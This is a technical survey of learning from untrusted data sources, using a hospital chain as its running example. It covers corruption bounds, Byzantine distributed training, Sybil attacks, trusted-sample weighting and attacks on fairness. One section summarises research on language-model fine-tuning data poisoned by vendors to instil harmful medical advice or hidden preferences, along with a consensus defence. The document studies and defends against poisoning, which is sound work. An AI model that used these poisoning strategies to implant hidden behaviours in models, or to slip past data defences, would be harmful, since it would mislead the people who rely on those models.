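An honest file contains 50.7 returns on average in one world and 49.3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5 in both. Histograms of the number of returns per honest file differ between the two worlds in only about 11% of their area. In the world where returns are the more likely outcome, the adversary adds files with few returns, and in the other it adds files with many. Making the histograms match takes about 9% of all files, and the adversary controls 20%. It fills its remaining files with the same mixture in both worlds. The learner then sees the same histogram in both worlds, even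 with a million files, so in one of them it makes the wrong choice with a probability of at least one half.

In general, the coins can have chances of (1 ± α/√(2m))/2, and the unavoidable excess risk is α/√(2m).

The square root of m appears because many flips distinguish two coins better than one. If the chances of heads differ by γ, the expected number of heads in a file differs by γm, while the standard deviation is only about √m/2. The overlap between the histograms therefore depends on γ√m, and an adversary with a fraction α of the files can hide a difference only if γ√m is of the order of α. If the files are merged, the learner has only the overall share of returns, and the same adversary can hide the difference between 62.5% and 37.5%.

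This construction works for every class covered by the lower bound of Konstantinov and colleagues, since any such class has two predictors that disagree about some case, and all patients could be that case. Their result for noisy labels adds a sampling term of √(d/(1280·Nm)) to α/(16m), but the two terms come from separate examples, one with only noise and one with only an adversary. The coin construction has both. It shows that α/√m is unavoidable with noisy labels and many sources, and that α/m is the right order only for noise-free labels. The outcome of a hospital stay is never fully predictable from the record, so the chain should plan for α/√m.

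### Learning from untrusted batches

Qiao and Valiant call each source's file a batch. In their motivating example, a company wants to learn how often each word follows a given phrase, using what millions of people type on their phones. No single person types enough to show this, and some people may try to embarrass the company by making its keyboard suggest something rude. The aim is to estimate a distribution over K possible words, with error measured in total variation, the largest error in the probability of any set of words.

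Jain and Orlitsky (2019) point out in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* that with three batches, one of them corrupted, the learner can average the two that agree best. This does about as well as one honest batch, whose error is on the order of √(K/m), which is large when the vocabulary is large. Qiao and Valiant proved that with enough batches the error falls to the order of α/√m, whatever the size of the vocabulary, with an extra term if honest people's habits differ. By the two-coin construction, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

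Their algorithm is too slow to use because it estimates the probability of every possible set of words separately, then looks for a distribution consistent with all the estimates. There are about a million sets for 20 words and about 10^30 for 100 words. The proof also requires α to be below 1/900. A second algorithm avoids listing the sets, but its running time is exponential in the length of a batch.

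Researchers then looked for faster methods:

- Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, used sum-of-squares programming, which replaces a hard search by a hierarchy of tractable optimisation problems. Going higher in the hierarchy brings the error closer to α/√m but takes longer. At the level where the error is within a factor of √(log(1/α)) of the optimum, the running time grows faster than any polynomial.
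- Jain and Orlitsky independently reached the same error in polynomial time, for any α up to 0.4.
- Chen, Li and Moitra (2020), in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*, combined the two approaches. If the distribution has a simple shape, such as a single peak, their polynomial-time method needs a number of batches that grows only with a power of the logarithm of K.

Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm has to work even though an honest batch can look nothing like the true distribution. Someone who types 100 words out of a vocabulary of 10,000 leaves at least 9,900 of them unused. For any one set of words, though, the share of an honest batch that falls in the set is usually within a few multiples of 1/√m of the set's true probability. The algorithm estimates that probability by the median share over all batches. It gives each batch a score of zero if its share is close to the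 median, and the squared distance from the median otherwise. If the total score for some set is too high, the algorithm deletes batches at random, with probability proportional to their scores. Each deleted batch is corrupted with a probability of at least 95%.

The remaining obstacle is finding a suspicious set among the 2^K candidates. Jain and Orlitsky compare the observed variance of the shares with the variance that honest sampling would produce, which is p(1 − p)/m for a set of probability p. They find a set whose observed variance is well above this value by approximately solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently.

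In the paper's simulations with up to 49% of the batches corrupted, the algorithm ran in a fraction of a second and was nearly as accurate as a method given the list of bad batches. The proved bound is far looser, at 100 · α · √(log(1/α)/m). The distance it bounds can never exceed 2, so with α = 0.2 the bound is uninformative unless a batch has more than about 160 words.

### From word counts to predictors

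Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, extended the approach to classification. For any class of finite VC dimension d and any α up to 0.4, they obtain an excess risk of the order of

α · √(log(1/α)/m)

with noisy labels allowed. The adversary's term in the bound of Konstantinov and colleagues also contains a factor of √d when written out in full, and here it is gone. Given enough sources, only the factor √(log(1/α)) separates this result from the two-coin floor.

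The improvement comes from judging the files together. The pairwise filter has to tolerate a difference of about √(d/m) between two files, because there are so many predictors that two honest files will differ by that much on some of them. The adversary can therefore shift all the corrupted files by that much on the same predictor. But honest files scatter by only about 1/√m on any one predictor, so a group of files that all deviate by √(d/m) in the same direction stands out.

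This requires many files. The number of sources must be at least of the order of

(d·log(m/α) + log(1/δ)) / α²

which is about 5,800 for d = 21, α = 0.2, m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. A company with millions of phones can meet this requirement, but a chain of ten hospitals cannot, so the pairwise filter's bound remains the relevant one for the hospitals.

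The general method is also not a practical algorithm. Jain and Orlitsky give a polynomial-time version for predictors that use a single measurement and flag patients whose value falls in one of a limited number of intervals. This version needs about √m/α times as many files, or 500 times in this example.

### The link to privacy

A phone company that learns from its customers' typing also has to keep what they type private. The usual standard is differential privacy, which limits how much the probability of any output can change when one person's data changes. In the person-level version, this limit holds even if that person's entire batch changes.

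This resembles robustness, since in both cases the output must not depend too much on a few batches. Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, used this resemblance to design an algorithm. They first built a new robust estimator that runs in polynomial time and, for small enough α, has error of the order of α · √(log(1/α)/m). They then scored each candidate distribution by the smallest number of batches that one must discard before the rest support it. Replacing one person's batch changes any score by at most one, so an algorithm that picks a candidate at random, strongly favouring low scores, reveals little about any single person.

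For K possible words, accuracy ε and a privacy parameter q, where a smaller q means stronger privacy, the required number of people is about

K/(ε²m) + K/(ε√m·q) + K/q

apart from logarithms. For 1,000 words, an accuracy of 0.05, q = 1 and 100 typed words per person, the three terms are 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000. With 10,000 typed words per person they are 40, 200 and 1,000. The last term does not depend on m, and Kamath and colleagues show that the whole expression is optimal up to logarithms. Under strict privacy, then, more data per person cannot replace more people, whereas under corruption more people cannot replace more data per person.

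Their robust estimator also lets a learner avoid the fourth root when patients' records and outcomes can take only finitely many values, α is small, and there are enough sources. The learner estimates the whole distribution and picks the best predictor for that estimate, so its excess risk is at most twice the estimation error. The estimator's error bound has only an extra √(log(1/α)), even against a flexible-set adversary, which may look at all the batches before choosing which ones to corrupt.

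The factor √(log(1/α)) is only about 2.1 even for α = 1%, and it may be unavoidable for fast algorithms. Kamath and colleagues prove that algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages cannot remove it with polynomial resources. Many known methods are of this type, but the result does not rule out a fast algorithm that works differently.

### Corrupted machines

The rates are almost the same for distributed training, where a Byzantine participant may send the server any gradients it likes. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that a server using the trimmed mean reaches an error of the order of

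α/√m + 1/√(Nm)

up to logarithms, and that this order is the best possible.

If the server uses the median instead, the proof requires weaker assumptions, but the bound gains a term of order 1/m. An average of m skewed quantities is still slightly skewed, so its median differs from its mean by an amount of order 1/m, and adding participants does not remove this difference. With 10,000 honest participants and m = 100 records each, 1/m is 0.01, while the sampling error is 0.001. The trimmed mean avoids this bias, but the server needs an upper limit on α to set the number of values it drops.

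Both results also require that extreme gradients are rare. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that under the weaker assumption that gradients have bounded variance, the best achievable error grows with √α instead of α, which is ten times as large when α = 1%. The multi-source theorem avoids this problem for classification because a predictor's loss on a record is either 0 or 1.

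Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, express the cost as a number of samples. For convex problems and any α below one half, the number that each participant must draw to reach an error of ε is about

1/(ε²N) + α²/ε²

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the first term is 1,000 for ten participants and 10 for 1,000 participants. The second is 400 in both cases, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid it. Solving α²/ε² = m for ε gives α/√m again.

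The agreement is reassuring because the proofs have little in common. The gradient methods are practical algorithms, but their analysis assumes a smooth and often convex loss. Konstantinov and colleagues assume only uniform convergence, but ignore computing time.

### Whether arbitrary messages are worse than bad data

Farhadkhani and colleagues found that Byzantine participants do at most a constant multiple of the harm done by participants who follow the procedure with bad data. That result applies to how well the model fits the honest training data, or to settings where participants draw fresh records at every step. Hospitals train repeatedly on the same records, so their model can also fail by fitting those records too closely.

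In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) study this second kind of failure through uniform stability, which is the most that replacing one honest training record can change the loss on any case. If the change is small, performance on the training data is a good guide to performance on new cases. They analyse a server that averages the N(1 − α) gradients that agree best, a rule known to be optimal for fitting the training data. For convex losses, bad data adds a term of order α/(1 − α) to the instability. Byzantine behaviour adds a term of at least order √(α/(1 − 2α)) once a third or more of the participants are corrupted. Without constants, these terms are 0.5 and 1 for α = 1/3, and 0.67 and 1.41 for α = 0.4.

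The attack behind the second term relies on the Byzantine hospitals seeing the gradients that the honest hospitals send. Suppose half of the honest hospitals push a parameter up and half push it down. The Byzantine hospitals send values in the same direction as the first half's but at least twice as large. The server looks for the gradients that agree best and discards the second half, so the parameter drifts a long way in one direction. But if a single honest record changes, the honest gradients change slightly, and the Byzantine hospitals respond by sending absurdly large values. The server discards those values and the parameter hardly moves, so one record has decided the outcome of the training. A hospital that only has bad data cannot do this, because it commits to its file before training starts and the loss function limits the size of its gradients.

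Boudou and colleagues construct a problem in which this difference also affects the gap between training error and error on new cases. With a third of the participants corrupted, that gap is larger under Byzantine attacks than under bad data by a factor on the order of 2, and the factor grows to more than √N/2 as the corrupted share approaches one half. In simulations with 15 participants, Byzantine attacks did more harm than the worst possible bad data for every number of corrupted participants from one to seven. Whether the two attacks differ by more than a constant factor when the corrupted share is below one third is still unknown. The construction is also rather special, because it uses one record per participant, a linear loss and honest participants who disagree as much as the loss allows.

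The hospitals in the multi-source model each send a file once and cannot react during training. The adversary in this model can read the honest files before it writes its own, whereas the poisoner that Boudou and colleagues study knows only the distributions they were drawn from. The bound of Konstantinov and colleagues holds despite this advantage.

For distributed training, Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a hospital prove that it computed its gradients from a file it committed to at the start, without revealing the file. A Byzantine participant could then do no more harm than one with bad data, but the proofs would not stop a hospital from committing to a false file.

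## Whether to trust the majority or a sample of one's own

The majority filter works only if more than half of the hospitals are clean, and a chain cannot tell from the ten files alone whether this is true. A chain that doubts it needs another reason for trusting one file over another, such as a few hundred records that its own staff have checked.

### Why one half is the limit

Suppose five of the ten hospitals report that every patient with a certain syndrome returned, and the other five report that none did. Either group could be honest, with the adversary having reversed the labels in the other. The ten files are the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell which case is true, just as it couldn't with a single dataset, however long the files are. An adversary that controls seven hospitals can use three of them to create the same kind of tie with the three honest ones, and put anything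 it likes in the other four.

This cannot happen when six of the ten hospitals are clean. Any two groups of six have at least two hospitals in common, and long files from those two cannot fit both worlds. Five clean hospitals are not enough for this argument, because two groups of five may have none in common.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, propose two ways to learn when most of the data may be corrupted. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. In semi-verified learning, the learner returns a single answer but receives a small sample verified to come from the target distribution.

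### Returning several answers

Let β = 1 − α be the clean fraction, and suppose only three of the ten hospitals are clean. The chain can look for three files whose pairwise discrepancies are all below the majority filter's threshold, train a predictor on them, set them aside, and repeat until no such group remains. Ten files yield at most three groups. At least one group contains a clean file, because otherwise the three clean files would remain and form another group.

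Every file in that group is close to a clean one. By the averaging argument used for the majority filter, the predictor trained on the group has excess risk at most 6s, where s is the uniform-convergence error for one file. The list therefore contains a good predictor, although the chain cannot tell which one. In general, the list has at most 1/β entries.

This procedure needs long files. Charikar and colleagues study the harder case of a single dataset in which a fraction β of the records is genuine and nothing links one record to another. False records that resemble the genuine ones can bias the result only a little, while very different ones form separate clusters. Their method returns a list of possible answers. When estimating an average in many dimensions, the best answer on the list has an error of about σ/√β, ignoring logarithms, where σ limits how widely the genuine data vary in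 any direction.

Many real sources, such as people who each rate a handful of films, lie between these two cases. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d measurements. If each honest person supplied many more than d records, one honest batch would be enough to find the weights. If each supplied only one record, the known algorithms would take time that grows exponentially with 1/β, and there is evidence that this is unavoidable.

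Das, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, found the first polynomial-time algorithm for batches of intermediate size. The 2025 algorithm works with smaller batches and returns a shorter list. Its adjustable exponent t is set to 1/2 in this comparison. The numbers are for β = 1% and leave out constants and logarithms. Here σ is the standard deviation of the label noise.

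| | Das and colleagues | Diakonikolas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest batch | 1/β = 100 | 1/β^t = 10 |
| Length of the list | 1/β² = 10,000 | 1/β = 100 |
| Error of the best answer | 10σ/√m | 3.2σ/√m |

A smaller t allows even smaller batches, but the algorithm then needs more batches, more time, and stronger assumptions about the distribution of the measurements.

The algorithm starts with a list of rough answers. For each one, it subtracts the predicted values from the labels and solves the easier problem that remains, which produces another list. To stop the number of answers from multiplying every round, Diakonikolas and colleagues keep an answer only if it fits some fraction β of the batches better than every answer that is far from it.

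### Using verified records to choose

Charikar and colleagues point out that choosing from a list of L answers takes only about log L verified records. The number also depends on the accuracy required. With about 960 verified records, one can choose among three predictors and be 95% confident that the chosen one's error is within 10 percentage points of the best one's. For training a weighted score of 20 measurements to the same excess risk, the uniform-convergence bound with c = 1 gives about 9,600 records.

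A learner that needs only a few verified records can do without them if it is allowed to return a list of answers. It picks small groups of untrusted records at random and computes an answer from each group as if its records were verified. If 30% of the records are genuine and the learner needs five, about one group in 400 is entirely genuine, so a list of several hundred answers will probably include a good one.

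Verified records cannot improve a list that has no accurate answer on it. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the error in typical semi-verified results depends on the clean fraction but does not usually fall as the number of clean samples grows. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can remove this limit. They estimate the average of a d-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. To guarantee an answer within a distance ε of the truth, the list needs about

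exp(log²(1/β) / ε²)

entries, up to a constant in the exponent, however many dimensions there are.

Choosing from this list takes about log²(1/β)/ε⁴ verified points, whereas averaging verified points alone takes about d/ε². If a quarter of the data is genuine and ε = 0.1, using the untrusted data reduces the number of verified points needed only when d is above roughly 190, ignoring constants. The list would then have about 10^83 entries, so the method is impractical at this accuracy, though the result shows what is possible.

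When each source supplies only a few labels, there is a sharp limit on what a verified sample can rescue. *A Data Prism* considers crowd workers who each judge r items as true or false, where a fraction β of the workers is good and errs independently with probability p < 1/2. The learner can recover almost all the true values if

r > log(1/β) / log(2 − 2p)

and if r is any smaller, the workers' answers may contain no information at all. Suppose one worker in eight is good and never errs, and each judges three items. There are eight possible patterns of answers, and the good workers all give the true one. The others can divide themselves equally among the remaining seven, so that all eight patterns are equally common. With four items there are 16 patterns, and the good workers make the true one more common than a sixteenth, so the answers can no longer be uniform.

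### Weighting sources by a trusted sample

Konstantinov and Lampert use a trusted sample to decide how much weight to give each source. They adapt a bound from domain adaptation to defend against corrupted data.

1. Compute the discrepancy between each source's file Sᵢ and the trusted sample T.
2. Choose weights wᵢ, non-negative and adding up to 1, that minimise Σ wᵢ · disc(Sᵢ, T) + λ · √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ), where mᵢ is the number of records in source i.
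3. Train a predictor to minimise the weighted average of its errors on the sources.

The first term in step 2 favours sources that resemble the trusted sample. The second is smallest when every record counts equally, so it favours using as much data as possible. Both come from a theorem about the predictor ĥ that step 3 produces. For any fixed weights, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ĥ) ≤ min over h in H of R(h) + 4 Σ wᵢ · Radᵢ + 2 Σ wᵢ · disc(Dᵢ, D) + 6 · √(ln(4/δ)/2) · √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

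where Dᵢ is the distribution of source i, D is the target distribution, and each mistake costs 1. Radᵢ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well predictors in H can fit purely random labels on mᵢ records. Konstantinov and Lampert leave it out of step 2 because the usual bounds on it hardly depend on the weights.

The parameter λ sets the balance between the two remaining terms. As λ grows without limit, the weights become proportional to file size, as in pooling. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the source closest to the trusted sample. If the trusted sample is itself one of the sources, its discrepancy is zero, so the learner trains on it alone. At intermediate values of λ, the trusted sample keeps all the weight only if every other source has a discrepancy of at least λ/√m_T, where m_T is the size of the trusted sample. With λ = 1 and 100 trusted records, the cut-off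 is 0.1. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation, training on part of the trusted sample, testing on the rest, and keeping the value that does best.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that is almost as tolerant of corrupted sources. It needs only one honest participant and a server that has trustworthy data of its own.

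### The experiments of 2019

Konstantinov and Lampert first tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products, using a linear predictor to classify each review as positive or negative. Each product was the target once. The learner had 100 trusted reviews of the target and 100 reviews of each other product, and they tested it on 500 further reviews of the target.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
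| Weighting by the trusted sample | 0.289 |
| Rescaling each source to the same mean and spread, then pooling | 0.298 |
| Trusted reviews only | 0.301 |
| Pooling | 0.312 |
| Medians of separately trained models | 0.325 to 0.329 |

Nobody had falsified these reviews, so the experiment tests how well the method handles sources of varying relevance. The method improved on using the trusted reviews alone by only 1.2 percentage points, but pooling all the additional data did worse than using none of it.

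The second set of experiments damaged the sources on purpose. Konstantinov and Lampert divided 30,000 images of animals into 60 groups of 500, used one group as the trusted sample, and corrupted between 0 and all 59 of the others. The task was to predict whether an animal had a given attribute, such as being black. There were 85 attributes and six kinds of damage:

- giving every image the same label
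- shuffling the labels
- permuting the numerical features that described each image
- blurring the images
- turning 30% of the pixels black or white
- swapping the red and blue colour channels

The next table shows how often weighting had a clearly lower error than each alternative, out of 510 combinations of attribute and damage. "Clearly" means that the difference in average error over 100 runs exceeded the sum of the two standard deviations. The geometric median combines 60 separately trained models by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to them.

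| Corrupted sources out of 59 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted group only | 505 | 497 | 487 | 475 | 442 | 325 | 0 |
| Pooling | 115 | 267 | 370 | 438 | 468 | 479 | 484 |
| Geometric median | 32 | 110 | 338 | 457 | 504 | 502 | 497 |

The geometric median works well until most sources are corrupted, and then it fails. The change is sharpest when the corruption gives every image the same label. With 20 of the 59 sources corrupted, the median was clearly worse than weighting for 19 of the 85 attributes, and with 30 corrupted, it was clearly worse for all 85. When all 59 were corrupted, weighting did about as well as training on the trusted group alone, which is the best result one can hope for in that case.

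None of the corruption was designed to defeat the method. An adversary who knew about the trusted sample could have made the corrupted files resemble it.

### How a trusted sample can fail

The theorem uses the true discrepancies between distributions, but the learner has to estimate them from the trusted sample. With 100 trusted records and predictors that are weighted scores of 20 measurements, the uniform-convergence bound with c = 1 allows some predictor's measured error to be off by 0.49. Only more trusted records reduce this inaccuracy. In the experiments, chance deviations in the trusted sample affected every source's discrepancy in a similar way, so a source with ordinary damage could still have a noticeably larger discrepancy. But a forger who can read the trusted records can copy those deviations and so appear closer to the target than honest hospitals do.

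This matters for one of the privacy arrangements that Konstantinov and Lampert suggest. If hospitals cannot share their files, the chain could send them the trusted sample and let each compute its own discrepancy. The paper proposes secure hardware to ensure that the hospitals compute it correctly, but a forger would still see the sample. In its alternative, the chain keeps the sample private and asks each hospital for gradients.

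A small trusted sample is more reliable for choosing among a few finished predictors than for measuring discrepancies over a whole class. With 100 records and 95% confidence, the estimated errors of three predictors are all within about 0.16 of their true values, compared with 0.49 for the whole class. A chain with few trusted records may therefore do better to group the files first and use its own records only to choose between the groups.

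The trusted sample can also come from the wrong population. FLTrust, a well-known defence for federated learning, gives the server a small clean dataset and scores each participant's update by its similarity to the server's own. *XFED* (2026) reports that when one class of examples is over-represented in the server's dataset, FLTrust is less accurate even without an attack and more vulnerable to attacks. According to *KeTS* (2025), FLTrust is also weak when participants' data differ greatly from each other, because the server's data then differ from theirs. If the chain's trusted records all came from the children's hospital, the weighting method would favour files about children.

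Finally, somebody may have tampered with the trusted sample. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) tested defences that compare suspicious data with a supposedly clean set. A single poisoned example in that set made one detector of poisoned data perform worse than random guessing. Poisoning 1% of the set reduced a standard measure of detection accuracy by almost 40% for another defence, which looks for poisoned models.

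Collecting a larger trusted sample makes such contamination more likely. If each record has a 0.1% chance of being an unnoticed forgery, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. *SAGE* (2026) therefore uses a small set of examples that someone has verified as either clean or poisoned, and learns from both kinds. Discrepancy is less fragile than the detectors in these tests, because changing 1% of the trusted records shifts any source's discrepancy by at most 0.01.

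### How a majority can be faked

An attacker who can register fake hospitals doesn't need to break into real ones. If ten honest hospitals take part, ten fake ones are enough to deny them a majority. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, simulated such an attack on ten hospitals that were jointly training a model to predict deaths in hospital. Three robust aggregators withstood the attack while the fake hospitals were in the minority. All three failed when half the participants were fakes that had trained on real records with reversed labels.

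One possible defence is to distrust participants whose updates are too similar. In the simulation, this stopped fake participants that sent nearly identical updates, but not those that added small variations. The defence also conflicts with the majority filter, which keeps a file because it agrees with others.

Tertulino and colleagues instead admit only hospitals that have a digital credential from a licensing authority. This kept out every fake hospital and preserved the model's performance even when 60% of the hospitals trying to join were fake. It did not stop licensed hospitals that reversed their own labels. The credential check and a median together withstood both attacks, because the check kept the fakes from outnumbering the honest hospitals.

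The credential check depends on an honest authority whose signing key nobody has stolen. It suits hospitals because governments already license them, but no comparable authority exists for anonymous websites. Credentials also don't guarantee that sources are independent. If two licensed hospitals buy their records from the same data vendor, any error the vendor makes counts as two votes.

*Game of Coding* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the decision to accept a set of reports depends only on the highest and lowest values. A thousand copies of a false report then have the same effect as one. The analysis assumes that the adversary rationally pursues its own interest, so it does not cover one that might do anything.

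### Agreement among fine-tuned language models

Companies that fine-tune language models often buy training examples from several vendors. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping only what a model learns from enough of the vendors' datasets. The learner knows which vendor supplied each example but not which vendors are reliable. A bad vendor knows the task and the original model, and may corrupt all of its examples.

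The main assumption is that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one, so the sources teaching the wanted behaviour need not be a majority. For example, the assumption holds if three of ten vendors teach the wanted skill and the other seven each teach a different bad habit, but it fails if four of those seven collude on the same bad habit.

The method has three stages.

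1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each vendor's data. These copies are the teachers.
2. Let the teachers jointly write new answers to the training prompts, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the new answers.

In the second stage, the simplest rule gives each token the lowest probability any teacher assigns it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one of two teachers starts 90% of its answers with an advertisement, and the other almost never does. Averaging would put the advertisement in about 45% of answers, but the minimum almost eliminates it. A second rule starts from the original model's probabilities. It changes a token's probability only if all teachers moved it in the same direction, and then only by the smallest of their changes.

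In the first experiment, two teachers learned to end every answer with a joke, and each learned to begin with its own odd prefix. The student ended 94% of its answers with a joke and never used either prefix. The second experiment replaced the prefixes with a preference for pandas or eagles, which the teachers had picked up from lists of numbers that never mentioned animals. The student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the original model's.

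In the third experiment, all four teachers learned a practical skill, recognising what a user's request is for, and one, two or three of them also learned to give harmful medical advice. The students recognised 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the original model, and gave harmful advice in 2.5% to 5% of 80 answers. This held even with three bad teachers, because the second rule lets a single good teacher block a change.

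That veto can also suppress useful behaviour. When one of four datasets omitted the joke, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. Narang and colleagues then tried a quorum, which uses the third-highest probability among the four teachers. With the quorum, the joke appeared in 104 of 128 answers, still without any of the prefixes. But in the medical experiment, the same quorum produced bad advice in 1, 13 and 36 of 80 answers as the number of bad teachers rose from one to three. The quorum must be larger than the number of sources that teach any bad habit but no larger than the number that teach the wanted skill, and the learner can't observe either number.

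In another test, five of six teachers had learned from bad medical data. The second rule gave bad advice in 5 of 320 answers, compared with 28 for a model trained on the pooled data. But the student trained on the rule's answers gave bad advice in 12 and kept the joke in only 203, compared with 251 for the rule itself, so the third stage can lose some of the benefit.

These experiments are easier than the problem a company would face. In the third one, the good teachers all had the same training data and differed only in random seed, as did the bad ones. The results therefore don't show that datasets from independent vendors would share the wanted skill and differ in their faults. Narang and colleagues did not test vendors that adapt their data to the consensus rule, and they give no worst-case guarantee. The second rule also requires trusting the original model, because it falls back on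 that model when the teachers disagree. Like the majority filter, the method fails if one company sells its data under several names, because each name counts as a separate source.

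## What happens when the damage is not the kind assumed

The majority filter guarantees accuracy, but a hospital chain may need more than accuracy from its predictor. Suppose the chain offers a home visit to every patient the predictor flags as likely to return, and wants men and women to receive visits at the same rate. A forger can then do harm without making the predictor less accurate.

### Why accuracy is not enough

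Demographic parity requires a predictor to flag the same share of each group. The parity gap of a predictor h on a dataset S measures how far it falls short:

Γ_S(h) = share of men flagged − share of women flagged

If men and women really return at different rates, a learner usually has to give up some accuracy to close the gap. Many fairness-aware learners measure the gap on the training data and penalise predictors for which it is large, so they depend on the sex recorded in each file.

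Suppose five hospitals each have equal numbers of men and women, and a predictor flags 30% of the men and 10% of the women, a gap of 0.2. Two of the hospitals then swap "male" and "female" in all their records. In the pooled data, only 60% of the recorded men are men, so the predictor flags 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22% of them, and 18% of the recorded women. The gap appears to be 0.04, so a learner that tolerates a gap of 0.05 would accept the predictor.

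If the predictors in H do not use sex as an input, the swap changes nobody's predicted or actual outcome, so the discrepancies between the files stay the same and the majority filter accepts all five. Even if the predictors use the group as an input, the discrepancy can fail to detect damage to a small group. If a minority makes up 2% of patients, forging all their records changes any predictor's error by at most 0.02, but it can change the share of the minority that a predictor flags from 0% to 100%.

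### The floor for fairness with one dataset

Keeping each source's data separate matters as much for fairness as for accuracy. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves that no learner can fully protect fairness if an adversary controls a fixed fraction of a single dataset, however large the dataset is.

An example shows why. Suppose 10% of the chain's patients belong to a minority, and two rare diagnoses, A and B, each account for 1% of all patients. In one possible world, everyone with A belongs to the minority and everyone with B to the majority. In the other, the reverse is true. Half the patients with each diagnosis return. The chain has to choose between two predictors. The first flags everyone with A and nobody with B, and the second flags everyone with B and nobody with A. Both also flag the same 9% of patients, all from the majority.

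The two predictors are equally accurate. In the first world, the one that flags A selects 10% of each group, which is perfect parity, while the one that flags B selects none of the minority and about 11% of the majority. An adversary that controls just under 2% of the records can add patients with A and B, with false group membership, until each diagnosis appears equally often in both groups. The learner then cannot tell which predictor is fair.

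In general, let p be the minority's share of patients, and let chance decide which fraction α of the records the adversary may replace. Konstantinov and Lampert show that for some classes, every learner can be led, with probability at least one half, to a predictor that is as accurate as possible but has a parity gap larger than necessary by at least

min(α/(2p), 1)

With 1% of the records corrupted, the adversary can raise the parity gap by 5 percentage points for a minority of 10% and by 25 points for a minority of 2%. In a second construction, the adversary raises both the error, by about α, and the parity gap, by about α/(2p), where α is the fraction of records corrupted and p is the minority's share of the data, when α and p are both small. With enough data, learners that minimise a weighted sum of the measured error and gap do no worse than these lower bounds, apart from constant factors.

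The theorem holds only for some classes because others make fairness trivial. For example, a predictor that flags nobody satisfies parity under any attack. Konstantinov and Lampert warn that where the theorem applies, the unfairness could go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the system does not record people's groups when it makes predictions.

### Two more distances between files

With separate files, a learner can compare the hospitals' parity gaps just as it compares their error rates. FLEA, the filter of Iofinova and colleagues, does this by adding two distances to the discrepancy. Disparity is the largest difference, over all predictors in the class, between the parity gaps on two files:

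disp(S₁, S₂) = max over h in H of |Γ_S₁(h) − Γ_S₂(h)|

In the example with swapped sexes, the predictor that flags 30% of men and 10% of women has a gap of 0.2 on a clean file and −0.2 on a corrupted one. The disparity is therefore at least 0.4, even though the swap leaves the discrepancy unchanged.

Disbalance is the difference between the shares of women in the two files. It is needed because a predictor that is fair on each file can be unfair when the files are merged. Suppose each file has 1,000 patients, and women make up half of the first and a tenth of the second, so the disbalance is 0.4. A predictor flags 60% of both sexes in the first file and 20% of both in the second, so the gap between the sexes is zero in each. In the merged data, it flags 320 of 600 women, or 53%, and 480 of 1,400 men, or 34%.

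FLEA adds the three distances to give each pair of files a single score, D. It then selects files as follows.

1. For each file, sort its scores against all N files, including the score of zero against itself.
2. Take the score at position βN in this list as the file's q-value. The fraction β must be more than one half and no more than the fraction of clean sources.
3. Keep the βN files with the lowest q-values, merge them, and run any learner on the result.

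For five hospitals, β = 0.6 works whenever at least three are clean, and it makes each file's q-value its third-lowest score. Suppose the score is about 0.05 between any two clean files, 0.05 between the two files with swapped sexes, and about 0.45 between a clean file and a swapped one. A clean file's sorted scores are then 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45, so its q-value is 0.05. A swapped file's scores are 0, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45, so its q-value is 0.45, and FLEA keeps the three clean files.

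This rule needs no threshold for how close two honest files should be. It only ranks the files.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose that the clean sources all draw from the target distribution, that they are in the majority, and that H has a finite VC dimension. If each file has enough records, then with probability at least 1 − δ, and against every fixed-set adversary, every predictor h in H satisfies

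|R_S(h) − R(h)| ≤ Õ(1/√m) and |Γ_S(h) − Γ(h)| ≤ Õ(1/√m)

S is the merged data that FLEA keeps, R(h) and Γ(h) are the true risk and parity gap, and Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. If the clean sources differ from the target, both bounds gain a term proportional to η.

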